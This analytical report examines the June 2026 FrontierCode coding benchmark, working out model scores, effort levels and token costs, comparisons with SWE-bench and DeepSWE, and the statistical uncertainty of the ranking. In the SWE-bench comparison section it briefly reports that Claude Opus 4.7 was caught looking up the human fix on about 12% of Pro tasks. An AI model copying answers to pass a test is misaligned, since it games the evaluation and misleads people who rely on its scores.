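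A large improvement over SWE-bench Pro is still plausible. Cognition put much more work into checking its tasks, and Pro was a weak benchmark to compare against. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. Lu and colleagues go further and call FrontierCode's scores "the most accurate ranking currently available". But a ranking's accuracy depends on the number of tasks as well as the quality of the grading, and the Diamond set has only 50 tasks.

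## The results of 8 June 2026, model by model

Claude Opus 4.8 came first on all three of FrontierCode's task sets. It scored 13.4% on Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), 34.3% on Main (the 100 hardest) and 51.8% on Extended (all 150). The sets are nested, so every Diamond task also counts towards the Main and Extended scores.

Lu and colleagues give scores for only four models in the text of the launch post and show the rest in charts. The table below adds figures that other people reported from those charts. An asterisk marks a less certain figure and a dash marks a missing one.

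| Model | Maker | Released | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | late May 2026 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 6.3% | 25.5% | about 45%* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 5.2%* | – | 43.2%* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 4.7% | – | 34.2%* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 2026 | 4.6%* | – | 36.0%* |
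| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | 2026 | – | – | – |
| SWE-1.6 | Cognition | spring 2026 | – | – | – |

Readers' comments suggest that the charts also included a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. One reader said Sonnet's results were comparable to Kimi's. Another remarked on how badly Cognition's own model, SWE-1.6, had done, which suggests that the test didn't favour it.

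The models differed in age. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 or 29 May, according to AINews (2026), less than two weeks before Cognition published the ranking. Google's entry came out on 19 February, according to AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results.

### Where the less certain figures come from

Most of the figures with an asterisk come from *【Deep Dive】Frontier Code*, by the blogger SchrodingCatAI, and need some correction. The post lists Main scores of 43.2% for Opus 4.7, 37.0% for Kimi K2.6, 36.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and 34.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first three are higher than Opus 4.8's 34.3%, but Lu and colleagues write that Opus 4.8 had a clear lead on Main. They also give 37% as Kimi's score on Extended, not Main.

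SchrodingCatAI almost certainly put four Extended scores in a table for Main, so this report lists them under Extended. The numbers look accurate, because they match Cognition's or Anthropic's wherever either company published the same result.

GPT-5.5's score of 25.5% on Main has better support, because Anthropic reports the same figure in its system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5, which came out the day after FrontierCode. The system card compares all the models at one effort level, xhigh, at which GPT-5.5 scored 5.7% on Diamond. People quote both this score and Cognition's 6.3%. Both are correct, but Cognition's is higher because it comes from GPT-5.5's best effort level, which wasn't xhigh.

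The estimate of about 45% for GPT-5.5 on Extended comes from a reader of the charts, who quoted 44.7% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh and 49.9% for Opus 4.8 at max, the highest level, but didn't name the task set. Both numbers are far above the two models' results on Main, so they must be for Extended. They are probably scores, since 49.9% is just below Opus 4.8's best Extended score of 51.8%. If they were pass rates, Opus 4.8 would have done several points worse at max than at its best level, which is possible but less likely.

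It is unclear which model came third on Diamond. Lu and colleagues list GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after Opus 4.8 and write that the others scored "even less". But SchrodingCatAI gives Opus 4.7 5.2%, higher than Gemini's 4.7%. Lu and colleagues may have been naming only each company's best model, in which case Google ranked third among companies but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth among models.

Gemini also drops back on the full set, Extended, where it was behind GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6 after being slightly ahead of both on Diamond. The three models are within a percentage point of one another on Diamond, so a small change in scores could change their order.

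### Scores on easy, middling and hard tasks

Each of the three sets adds 50 tasks to the one before, so we can also work out how a model did on the tasks outside Diamond. Main is half Diamond and half somewhat easier tasks, and its score is the average of the two halves. Extended adds the 50 easiest tasks. That gives:

```text
middle 50 tasks  = 2 × Main − Diamond
easiest 50 tasks = 3 × Extended − 2 × Main
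```

Three models have enough figures to calculate scores for the middle 50 and easiest 50 tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 2 × 34.3 − 13.4 = 55.2% on the middle 50 and 3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3 = 86.8% on the easiest 50. GPT-5.5's row uses its results at xhigh, and its score on the easiest 50 depends on the 44.7% that a reader took from the charts.

| | Easiest 50 | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
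| GPT-5.5 | 83%* | 45% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |

These are approximations, because a model's best effort level may differ from one set to another, in which case the subtraction mixes results from two levels. This isn't a problem for Opus 4.8 on the middle tasks, because Anthropic's results at xhigh match Cognition's on both Diamond and Main. The figures for the easiest tasks are less certain, since a one-point error on Extended changes them by three points.

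Opus 4.8 leads Kimi by about 8 points on the easiest tasks, 27 on the middle ones and 10 on the hardest. Both models usually succeed on the easiest tasks and usually fail on the hardest, which leaves less room for a gap at either end. But Opus 4.8 scores twice as much as Kimi on the middle tasks and three and a half times as much on the hardest, so the ratio on Diamond alone makes Kimi look further behind than it does on most of the benchmark.

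Lu and colleagues report "a large gap" between open-source models and the best ones, which is a fair description of the results on the middle tasks. A team whose work resembled the easiest 50 tasks would notice much less difference between the two models, and might reasonably choose whichever cost less.

GPT-5.5 is closer to Opus 4.8 throughout. It trails by about 4 points on the easiest tasks, 10 on the middle ones and 8 on the hardest.

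Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, according to AI Stats, only six weeks before Opus 4.8. The Diamond score rose from 5.2% to 13.4% between the two models. By the same arithmetic, if SchrodingCatAI's figures are right, the average on the other 100 tasks also rose, from about 62% to 71%. The gain was 8 or 9 points in both cases, but it looks more dramatic on Diamond because the starting score was so low.

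Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which tasks were hardest. If they ranked tasks by how often models failed them, some of the drop from 87% to 13% comes from the sorting itself, because tasks that models failed through bad luck would have been more likely to end up in Diamond.

### How many tokens the models used

Opus 4.8 led, but GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens. Lu and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.5 offered the better balance of cost and ability.

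The chart figures for Extended give a more concrete idea of the difference:

| | GPT-5.5 at xhigh | Claude Opus 4.8 at max |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Extended | 44.7% | 49.9% |
| Tokens per task | 21,000 | 75,000 |
| Tokens per full mark earned | about 47,000 | about 150,000 |

The last row divides the tokens by the score. A patch earns a full mark if it meets every criterion, so a model that scored 50% would need two tasks on average to earn one.

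Opus 4.8 used about 3.6 times as many tokens and scored 5.2 points higher. This comparison slightly understates its performance because max wasn't its best setting. It scored 51.8% at its best setting, and if that was lower than max, it probably used fewer tokens too.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. Companies charge different prices per token, and their models divide text differently, so the same paragraph can count as more tokens for one model than for another. A customer would do better to compare the cost of each finished task.

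Someone using GPT-5.5 could spend the savings on more attempts. On Diamond its best pass rate was 7.2%, according to SchrodingCatAI. If four attempts were independent and every task were equally hard for the model, the chance of at least one passing patch would be:

```text
1 − (1 − 0.072)⁴ = 0.26
```

That 26% is well above the 14.5% of single attempts on which Opus 4.8 passed, but it is the most that four attempts could achieve. If GPT-5.5 always solves the same few tasks and never solves the others, four attempts would leave it at about 7%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and Cognition didn't publish the results for each task that are needed to calculate it.

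Someone would also have to read four patches and pick out the mergeable one without the maintainer's rubric. That might take a few minutes for a small patch, but for a difficult change to an unfamiliar codebase, the reviewer's time could easily cost more than the tokens saved.

### Whether more effort helped

On Diamond, extra reasoning effort made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which describes a chart in Anthropic's system card, puts the model's score at around 5–6% at every level. The exact pass rates are slightly higher. Five attempts at each of 50 tasks produced 250 patches per level, of which 16 were mergeable at xhigh, the highest setting, and 18 at the level where GPT-5.5 did best.

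Opus 4.8's scores rose less steadily with effort. A reader of Cognition's charts reported 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, and Anthropic reports 13.4% at xhigh. The drop from low to medium is probably chance, since 2.3 points is equivalent to about six patches out of 250. The rise to 13.4% is larger and suggests that more effort did help.

Opus 4.8's big lead on Diamond depends on the higher effort settings. At low effort it was only about two points ahead of GPT-5.5's best score, and at medium it was slightly behind. The headline score therefore doesn't reflect performance at medium, which a user might choose to save money. It also isn't quite what a user would get at the default setting, high, which lies between medium and xhigh.

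Opus 4.8 scored no higher at max effort than at xhigh on Diamond or Main. Cognition reports the model's best score at any effort level, and on both that score matches the one at xhigh. On Extended, its score at max was about two points below its best.

It isn't clear why more thinking made so little difference. On the `LOG_WARNING()` task, Opus 4.8 kept writing a patch that worked but failed a blocker. One possibility is that it treats patches like this as finished, so more thinking doesn't lead it to change them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5 gained a great deal from extra effort on the same set.

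### What the 13.4% means

Hyrax, a company that sells a tool for checking and submitting AI-written patches, summed up the results in the headline *FrontierCode: 86.6% of AI PRs Fail the Merge Bar*. The figure is 100 minus 13.4, and the article describes it as the share of Opus 4.8's pull requests that the maintainers would reject.

That reading treats the score as a pass rate, although missed non-blockers lower only the score. Anthropic published both measures at xhigh, and together they give the average score of the patches that passed:

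| | Score | Pass rate | Average score of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Diamond | 13.4% | 14.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5, Diamond | 5.7% | 6.4% | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Main | 34.3% | 37.3% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5, Main | 25.5% | 28.2% | 0.90 |

On Diamond, then, 85.5% of Opus 4.8's patches failed, not 86.6%. The correction is small there but grows as scores rise. Hyrax also takes the score of 51.8% on Extended to mean that roughly half of the model's patches failed. If passing patches averaged 0.92 on that set too, about 56% passed and 44% failed.

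Opus 4.8 led because its patches got past the blockers more than twice as often as GPT-5.5's. The last column also shows that patches that got past the blockers usually did well on everything else, whichever model had written them. The finer points of style and readability that maintainers marked as non-blockers therefore had very little effect on the ranking. If GPT-5.5's passing patches had been as good as Opus 4.8's, its Diamond score at xhigh would have risen only from 5.7% to 5.9%.

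A more serious problem is that the headline says "AI PRs", when the figure describes one model on the hardest third of a deliberately difficult benchmark. The same model scored about 87% on the easiest third. Neither number measures how often maintainers reject AI-written pull requests in general, because the tasks weren't chosen to be typical of everyday work.

Nor did maintainers reject these particular patches, since the grader only applied criteria that they had written beforehand.

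Anthropic describes the blockers as primarily hidden unit tests. If that is right, many of the failed patches probably didn't do what the task required, rather than just being untidy, and SWE-bench's grading method could have caught them too.

About 36 of Opus 4.8's 250 patches on Diamond passed, but the average doesn't show how those passes were spread across tasks. The model might have solved seven tasks on nearly every attempt, or 36 different tasks once each. In the first case, a developer could learn which kinds of work to give it. In the second, almost any task might be worth trying, but the developer would have to check every patch very carefully.

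Opus 4.8's 51.8% on Extended is fairer to compare with SWE-bench scores than its 13% on Diamond, because Diamond leaves out the easier two-thirds of FrontierCode, while SWE-bench covers both easy and hard tasks. Latent Space compared the 13% with the scores above 50% that are common on SWE-bench-style tests, and took the gap as a sign that coding is much less "solved" than those scores suggest.

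## How the June ranking compares with SWE-bench standings

Among the models on the first FrontierCode leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 also had the highest published scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The order of the models below it differed between Pro and FrontierCode. GPT-5.5 was behind Opus 4.7 on Pro but slightly ahead of it on FrontierCode. Kimi K2.6 was level with GPT-5.5 on Pro but clearly behind it on FrontierCode.

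### The published scores

Most SWE-bench scores come from the companies that make the models. The Opus figures below are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, and the GPT-5.5 figure is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The Gemini and Sonnet figures are from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), and the Kimi figures are from Moonshot AI's launch post for Kimi K2.6. For GPT-5.4 mini, the table uses OpenAI's score as CAIS quotes it.

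| Model | Verified | Pro | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | max effort, average of 5 runs, harness not named |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% | harness not named |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% | xhigh effort, OpenAI's research environment, harness not named |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 58.6% | Moonshot's own harness, average of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 54.4% | xhigh effort, harness not named |
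| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | high effort, single attempt, harness not named |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | – | max effort, harness not named |

GPT-5.5 has no Verified score because OpenAI stopped reporting that benchmark two months before the model came out. Moonshot is the only company that describes its harness alongside the scores. It adapted the open-source SWE-agent harness and gave the model a command line and a few tools for viewing and editing files.

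These differences in setup matter, as CAIS's runs of two slightly older models show. According to their makers, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. When CAIS ran both in the same harness, Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. GPT-5.4 went from 4.3 points ahead to 6.2 points behind.

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on Pro, almost exactly the size of that swing. The change of harness favoured Claude, though, so running the newer pair in Terminus-2 would probably have widened the lead. The smaller gaps in the table are much less secure, and a different harness could easily reverse GPT-5.5's 4.4-point lead over Gemini. CAIS's article gives a Terminus-2 score for only one model in the table, GPT-5.4 mini, so there is no complete ranking in a single harness to replace the companies' figures.

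### Which models change places

Six models have scores on both Pro and FrontierCode. This is how they rank among themselves:

| | Pro | FrontierCode Extended | FrontierCode Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3= | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3= | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Extended gives the same order as Pro, except that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 swap places and GPT-5.5 is no longer tied with Kimi. On Diamond, Kimi also drops to last and Gemini rises to fourth.

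Spearman's rank correlation with Pro is 0.90 for Extended and 0.61 for Diamond. A value of 1 means two lists have the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Six models are too few to show much about whether the two benchmarks agree. Random rankings would produce a correlation of 0.61 or higher about one time in nine, so the Diamond figure is very weak evidence of agreement. A correlation of 0.90 or higher would occur about one time in 70, which is more convincing. But GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini are only 0.2 points apart on Pro, and swapping them would change the correlations to 0.84 and 0.67. The models also aren't independent examples, since two are versions of Opus and two belong to the GPT-5 family.

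Diamond's lower correlation may not mean much, because the bottom four models' scores there are so close together.

There are only four models to compare on Verified, too few for a useful correlation. They rank in the same order as on Diamond: Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, Gemini and Kimi.

The most interesting difference is that GPT-5.5 ranks above Opus 4.7 on FrontierCode but trails it by 5.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. One possible reason is copying, since Datacurve caught Opus 4.7 looking up the human fix on Pro but never caught GPT-5.5 doing so. At the 12% rate Datacurve reported, Opus 4.7 would have looked up the fix on about 88 of the 731 public tasks, and its lead is only about 42 tasks. But Datacurve checked its own runs, not Anthropic's, and Opus 4.7 might have solved many of those tasks without looking. Anthropic also says that Pro's solutions have not leaked publicly.

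### Two other benchmarks

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 tasks from 91 repositories. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so no model could have seen the solutions in training, and it ran every model in mini-SWE-agent. *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Opus 4.7 scored 54% in May. Opus 4.8, released later, scored 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

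Datacurve revised the leaderboard on 20 June. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) lists the new scores as 67% ± 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 59% ± 2 points for Opus 4.8. The two ranges meet at 61%, so GPT-5.5 was probably ahead, though its lead was smaller than before. GPT-5.5 also cost $7.23 per task, against $13.22 for Opus 4.8, and used about a third as many tokens.

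Opus 4.8 also isn't first on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In Anthropic's own comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 74.6%. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 at high effort, which is below its top setting.

Opus 4.8 comes first on APEX-SWE, a benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and check data for AI developers. It scored 45.3% at high effort, ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex at 41.5%, according to Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*. The benchmark has two kinds of task. Opus 4.8 led by 10 points on "Observability" tasks, which involve finding and fixing faults in running software, but came fourth on "Integration" tasks, which involve building systems out of several services.

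This adds less support for FrontierCode's ranking than it seems. GPT-5.3 Codex is an older model than GPT-5.5, and Mercor's announcement gives no APEX-SWE score for GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show which of FrontierCode's top two is better. Cognition also helped make APEX-SWE. Ben Pan, Sam Lee and Silas Alberti were among the researchers who introduced it in March (Hiremath, Kottamasu et al., 2026), and all three also worked on FrontierCode. The grading is similar too. Each APEX-SWE task has a rubric that covers code style as well as whether the code works, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*.

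DeepSWE is therefore the more independent check, although Datacurve is a competitor with its own benchmark to promote. The DeepSWE ranking mostly matches FrontierCode's, but a different model comes first. Opus 4.7 is third on both, and Kimi, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini fill the last three places.

### Why the gaps look so different

Score gaps between models are harder to compare across the two benchmarks than rankings, because Diamond scores are close to zero and Verified scores are close to 100%. The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is an example. An asterisk again marks a less certain figure.

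| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Gain in points | New score ÷ old score | Reduction in missing marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.6% | 88.6% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.3% | 69.2% | 4.9 | 1.08 | 14% |
| FrontierCode Extended | 43.2%* | 51.8% | 8.6 | 1.20 | 15% |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 5.2%* | 13.4% | 8.2 | 2.58 | 9% |

Opus 4.8 scored more than two and a half times as high as Opus 4.7 on Diamond and practically the same on Verified. The last column shows that the two improvements are similar when measured by the reduction in missed marks. These fell from 12.4% to 11.4% on Verified, a reduction of about 8%, and from 94.8% to 86.6% on Diamond, a reduction of about 9%.

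Both measures are valid, but a ratio is very sensitive to small gains when the starting score is low. Solving one more task out of 100 doubles a score of 1 but raises a score of 60 by less than 2%. On Verified, even a perfect score would have been only 1.14 times Opus 4.7's.

The comparison is fairer on tasks where the models score at similar levels. Pro scores range from 54% to 69%, and scores are in about the same range on the 100 FrontierCode tasks that are in Extended but not in Diamond. A model's average on those tasks is (3 × Extended − Diamond) / 2. The DeepSWE column uses the May scores and Opus 4.8's 58%.

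| | Pro | FrontierCode without Diamond | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 71% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 64%* | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 62%* | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 52%* | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 49%* | 10% |

All six models score within 6 points of their Pro results on FrontierCode's 100 tasks. The gap between Opus 4.8's 69.2% on Pro and its 13.4% on Diamond is therefore largely because Diamond contains only the 50 hardest tasks. The two benchmarks may still differ in strictness, since FrontierCode's tasks might be easier than Pro's but graded more harshly.

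With the levels matched, we can compare the gaps in points:

- Kimi is level with GPT-5.5 on Pro and about 11 points behind it on FrontierCode.
- Gemini is about 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on Pro and 15 behind on FrontierCode.
- Opus 4.8 is about 5 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on Pro and 9 ahead on FrontierCode.
- Opus 4.8 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Pro and only 7 ahead on FrontierCode.

Kimi and Gemini are closer to GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro than on FrontierCode, and the gap between the two Opus models is larger on FrontierCode. But GPT-5.5 is closer to Opus 4.8 on these FrontierCode tasks than on SWE-bench Pro, which is easy to miss because Opus 4.8's Diamond score is more than twice GPT-5.5's.

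Using Diamond alone would give a confusing result for Gemini. It trails GPT-5.5 by 1.6 points on Diamond and 4.4 points on Pro, but the Diamond gap is smaller because GPT-5.5 scores only 6.3% there, so Gemini cannot fall far behind in points. By ratio, the gap is larger on Diamond, where GPT-5.5 scores 1.3 times as much as Gemini, compared with 1.1 times on Pro.

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting matched Opus 4.7's best result on Pro, achieved at max effort. On Diamond, Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort, higher than Opus 4.7's best score of 5.2%.

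### What could explain the differences

FrontierCode uses the same grading and style of prompt throughout, so Cognition's results give some direct evidence about the effect of difficulty. Kimi trails GPT-5.5 by about 4 points on the easiest 50 tasks and by about 17 on the middle 50. An easy enough benchmark would therefore make the two models look almost equal. But average difficulty can't fully explain why Kimi matches GPT-5.5 on Pro and trails it on FrontierCode, because GPT-5.5 scores about the same on Pro as on the 100 FrontierCode tasks outside Diamond.

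Some of that may come from the harness. Moonshot ran Kimi on Pro in its own harness and may have tuned the two to work well together, which Cognition had less reason to do.

If OpenAI's audit was right, a model could fairly score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 scored 5 points higher, so it must have passed at least 25 of the tasks that OpenAI called faulty. It may have remembered the required details from training or guessed them, or OpenAI may have been wrong to call some of those tasks faulty.

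Mercor tested this more directly with a held-out extension of Verified, which models shouldn't have seen. Opus 4.8 fell from 88.5% on the original to 63.3% on the extension, while Grok 4.5, a newer model from xAI, fell only from 81.7% to 70.7%. A harder extension would lower both scores, but we wouldn't expect it to move Opus 4.8 from 7 points ahead to 7 points behind. That suggests familiarity with the original tasks had helped Opus 4.8 more than Grok 4.5. Mercor sells datasets of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that the public ones are unreliable.

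Mercor's comparison doesn't include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Kimi K2.6, so it can't show whether leaks made those models look closer together than they were. Results on DeepSWE hint that leaks or easy tasks can have that effect. The leading models are within 30 points of one another on Pro but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE. But DeepSWE's solutions also need 5.5 times as much code as Pro's, and a weak model could fail for that reason even if it had never seen a Pro solution.

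FrontierCode's wider range of languages is the explanation with the least support. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages and, like Verified, grades solutions only with tests. If Kimi were much weaker outside Python, it should fall further behind on Multilingual, but it trails Opus 4.8 by 7.7 points there and by 8.4 on Verified. FrontierCode covers 12 languages, at least three of which aren't in Multilingual, but these scores show no sign of a large effect.

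Short prompts make a benchmark harder, but they don't necessarily widen the gaps between models' scores. When Deng and colleagues removed the extra instructions from SWE-bench Pro, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2. Both were strong models from 2025, though, and a weaker model's score might have dropped more.

Cognition emphasises that FrontierCode, unlike SWE-bench, grades code quality, but the published data can't isolate the effect of this difference. DeepSWE grades only what the code does, yet it puts Kimi 46 points behind GPT-5.5, a much larger gap than on any part of FrontierCode. Kimi's low scores on FrontierCode are therefore not good evidence that it writes untidy code, since it may just solve fewer of the problems.

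FrontierCode's quality criteria might explain why Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 there and loses to it on DeepSWE. METR's maintainers found GPT-5 well behind the Anthropic models on code quality, and GPT-5.5 might have the same weakness. But SWE-bench Pro doesn't grade quality either, and Opus 4.8 has a larger lead there than on FrontierCode's 100 easier tasks. If the quality criteria were the main reason for its lead, we would expect a smaller lead on Pro. The harness could also be responsible, because DeepSWE runs both models in mini-SWE-agent, while FrontierCode also uses their makers' own harnesses.

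Regrading the models' FrontierCode patches using only the hidden tests would show how much the quality criteria affect the ranking. If the order and the gaps stayed the same, the criteria would be adding little, but if Opus 4.8 lost its lead, they would explain that lead. Cognition could do this without running the models again, since its grader applies the tests and the other criteria separately, but Lu and colleagues report only the combined results.

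## How firm the first ranking was

Claude Opus 4.8 would very probably come first again if Cognition reran the same 50 Diamond tasks. It would be much less certain to beat GPT-5.5 on 50 new tasks of the same kind. The order of the other models on Diamond means very little.

Cognition published the scores without error bars. On launch day, the developer theo asked about variance and reproducibility, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Most of the public answers to such questions come from swyx, who writes the newsletter and worked on FrontierCode. He replied informally to readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Lu and colleagues credit him as an external contributor, so his replies aren't official company statements.

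### Fifty tasks and no error bars

Luck affects a FrontierCode score in two ways. A model may write a good patch on one run and a bad one on the next. Cognition could also have ended up with a different 50 tasks, some of which would have suited another model better.

The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies by chance. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Choosing *n* is difficult here because each model made 250 attempts on Diamond, five at each of 50 tasks. *n* is effectively 50 if all five runs of a task always agree, since the last four add no information, and 250 if the five runs are as independent as runs on five different tasks.

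```text
If the five runs always agree (n = 50):
    Opus 4.8:  √(0.134 × 0.866 / 50) = 4.8 points
    GPT-5.5:   √(0.063 × 0.937 / 50) = 3.4 points
    The gap:   √(4.8² + 3.4²)        = 5.9 points
    7.1 / 5.9 = 1.2 standard errors

If all 250 runs are independent:
    The gap:   5.9 / √5 = 2.6 points
    7.1 / 2.6 = 2.7 standard errors
```

The formula assumes that every patch scores either 0 or 1. That is nearly true on Diamond, where most patches score 0 and the rest average about 0.9.

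If the two models were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 1.2 standard errors about 23% of the time, and a gap of at least 2.7 less than 1% of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real.

The answer therefore depends on how closely runs of the same task agree. If *r* is the correlation between two runs of a task, the 250 runs are equivalent to 250 / (1 + 4*r*) independent ones, and the gap reaches two standard errors only if *r* is below about 0.2. The real correlation is probably higher, because some tasks are much harder than others. On the `LOG_WARNING()` task, for example, Opus 4.8 consistently made the same choice. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors.

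All of this is about how the models would do on new tasks. In a rerun on the same 50 tasks, only the variation between runs would matter, and the standard error from that variation can't be larger than the figure for 250 independent runs. The gap is then at least 2.7 standard errors, so a rerun would probably have the same winner.

The same calculation for other pairs of models gives very different results:

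| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard errors if runs always agree | Standard errors if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5, Diamond | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro, Diamond | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5, Main | 8.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.8 over Kimi K2.6, Main | 18.3 | 3.1 | 6.8 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Kimi on Main holds even in the worst case, but GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini on Diamond could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 on Main and Extended, but these results don't separately confirm its lead because both sets include the Diamond tasks.

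When a reader asked why the charts had no error bars, swyx replied that reasonable confidence intervals would need 50 or more runs, which he didn't see other people doing. But far fewer runs are enough to calculate an interval. METR published 95% confidence intervals for its merge rates even though each model in its study had only one attempt at a task.

Extra runs would also help less than extra tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, going from five runs to 50 would cut the standard error of the gap only from 4.6 points to 4.2. Keeping five runs and doubling the number of tasks would cut it to 3.2.

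(In the same reply swyx called the metric "pass@5", which normally means that at least one of five attempts succeeds. This looks like a slip, since Lu and colleagues describe an average over the five runs.)

His other defence was that each problem has 20 to 40 rubric items. These make the grading of each patch more detailed, but they don't replace tasks. With thirty criteria for Larder's egg bug, we might know exactly how good one patch is but not whether the model could add a shopping list. The items also aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the task will fail many of them together. Once a patch fails a blocker, its results on the other items no longer affect the score.

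Fifty programming tasks are too few to justify the confidence that would come from treating 30 items on each task as 1,500 independent tests. The standard error of the gap would then be about 1.1 points, and Opus 4.8's lead would be more than six standard errors.

### Comparing the models task by task

Both models attempted the same tasks, but the calculations above treat them as if they had worked on separate sets. Cognition could test the ranking more precisely by comparing the two models' results on each task.

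Suppose for simplicity that a model either always solves a task or never does, and that Opus 4.8 solves 7 of the 50 and GPT-5.5 solves 3. That is close to their real scores. The same totals could arise in different ways:

| | Both solve | Only Opus 4.8 solves | Only GPT-5.5 solves | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's 3 are among Opus 4.8's 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
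| The models solve different tasks | 0 | 7 | 3 | 34% |

Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails help to decide which is better. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solves such a task, so a 4–0 split is as surprising as four coin tosses that all land the same way. Neither result in the table would be conclusive, but the first would be considerably stronger evidence that Opus 4.8 is better.

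The method has more statistical power on all 150 tasks. If the Extended scores are treated as shares of tasks solved, Opus 4.8 solved about 78 and GPT-5.5 about 67. If Opus 4.8 solved every task that GPT-5.5 did, they would differ on 11 tasks, all in Opus 4.8's favor. A split that one-sided would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the models were equally good. The evidence would be much weaker if each model solved many tasks that the other failed.

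Cognition could publish its results for each task, identifying the tasks by number to avoid revealing what they are. With five runs per task, it could also count partial differences between models, such as four passes against one.

Cognition's choice of the 50 hardest tasks for Diamond may also have favored newer models. Opus 4.8 came out less than two weeks before the benchmark, so most of the work on the tasks must have happened before its release. If Cognition ranked tasks by how often the models available at the time failed them, Diamond would contain many tasks that those models were unusually bad at. This could have lowered the score of GPT-5.5, which was released in April, without affecting Opus 4.8's. It can't explain Opus 4.8's first place on Extended, which includes every task, but it could have exaggerated the two-to-one ratio on Diamond.

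### Each model at its best effort level

Reporting each model's highest score across effort levels can favour models with more levels, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to good luck.

If extra effort made no real difference to a model and each effort level's score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of five levels would be about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of four about 1.5. A model with only one level would get no boost. The 1.5-point standard error is roughly right for GPT-5.5 if its runs are independent.

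Having five levels rather than four therefore adds about 0.2 points, which is negligible compared with a 7.1-point gap. Having five rather than one matters more, and could change the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6, whose Diamond scores are all within a point of one another.

In his reply, swyx wrote that he had charted the results in many ways and was satisfied that the method introduced no meaningful bias into the ranking. He summed up his answer as "trust me bro" and didn't publish the analysis.

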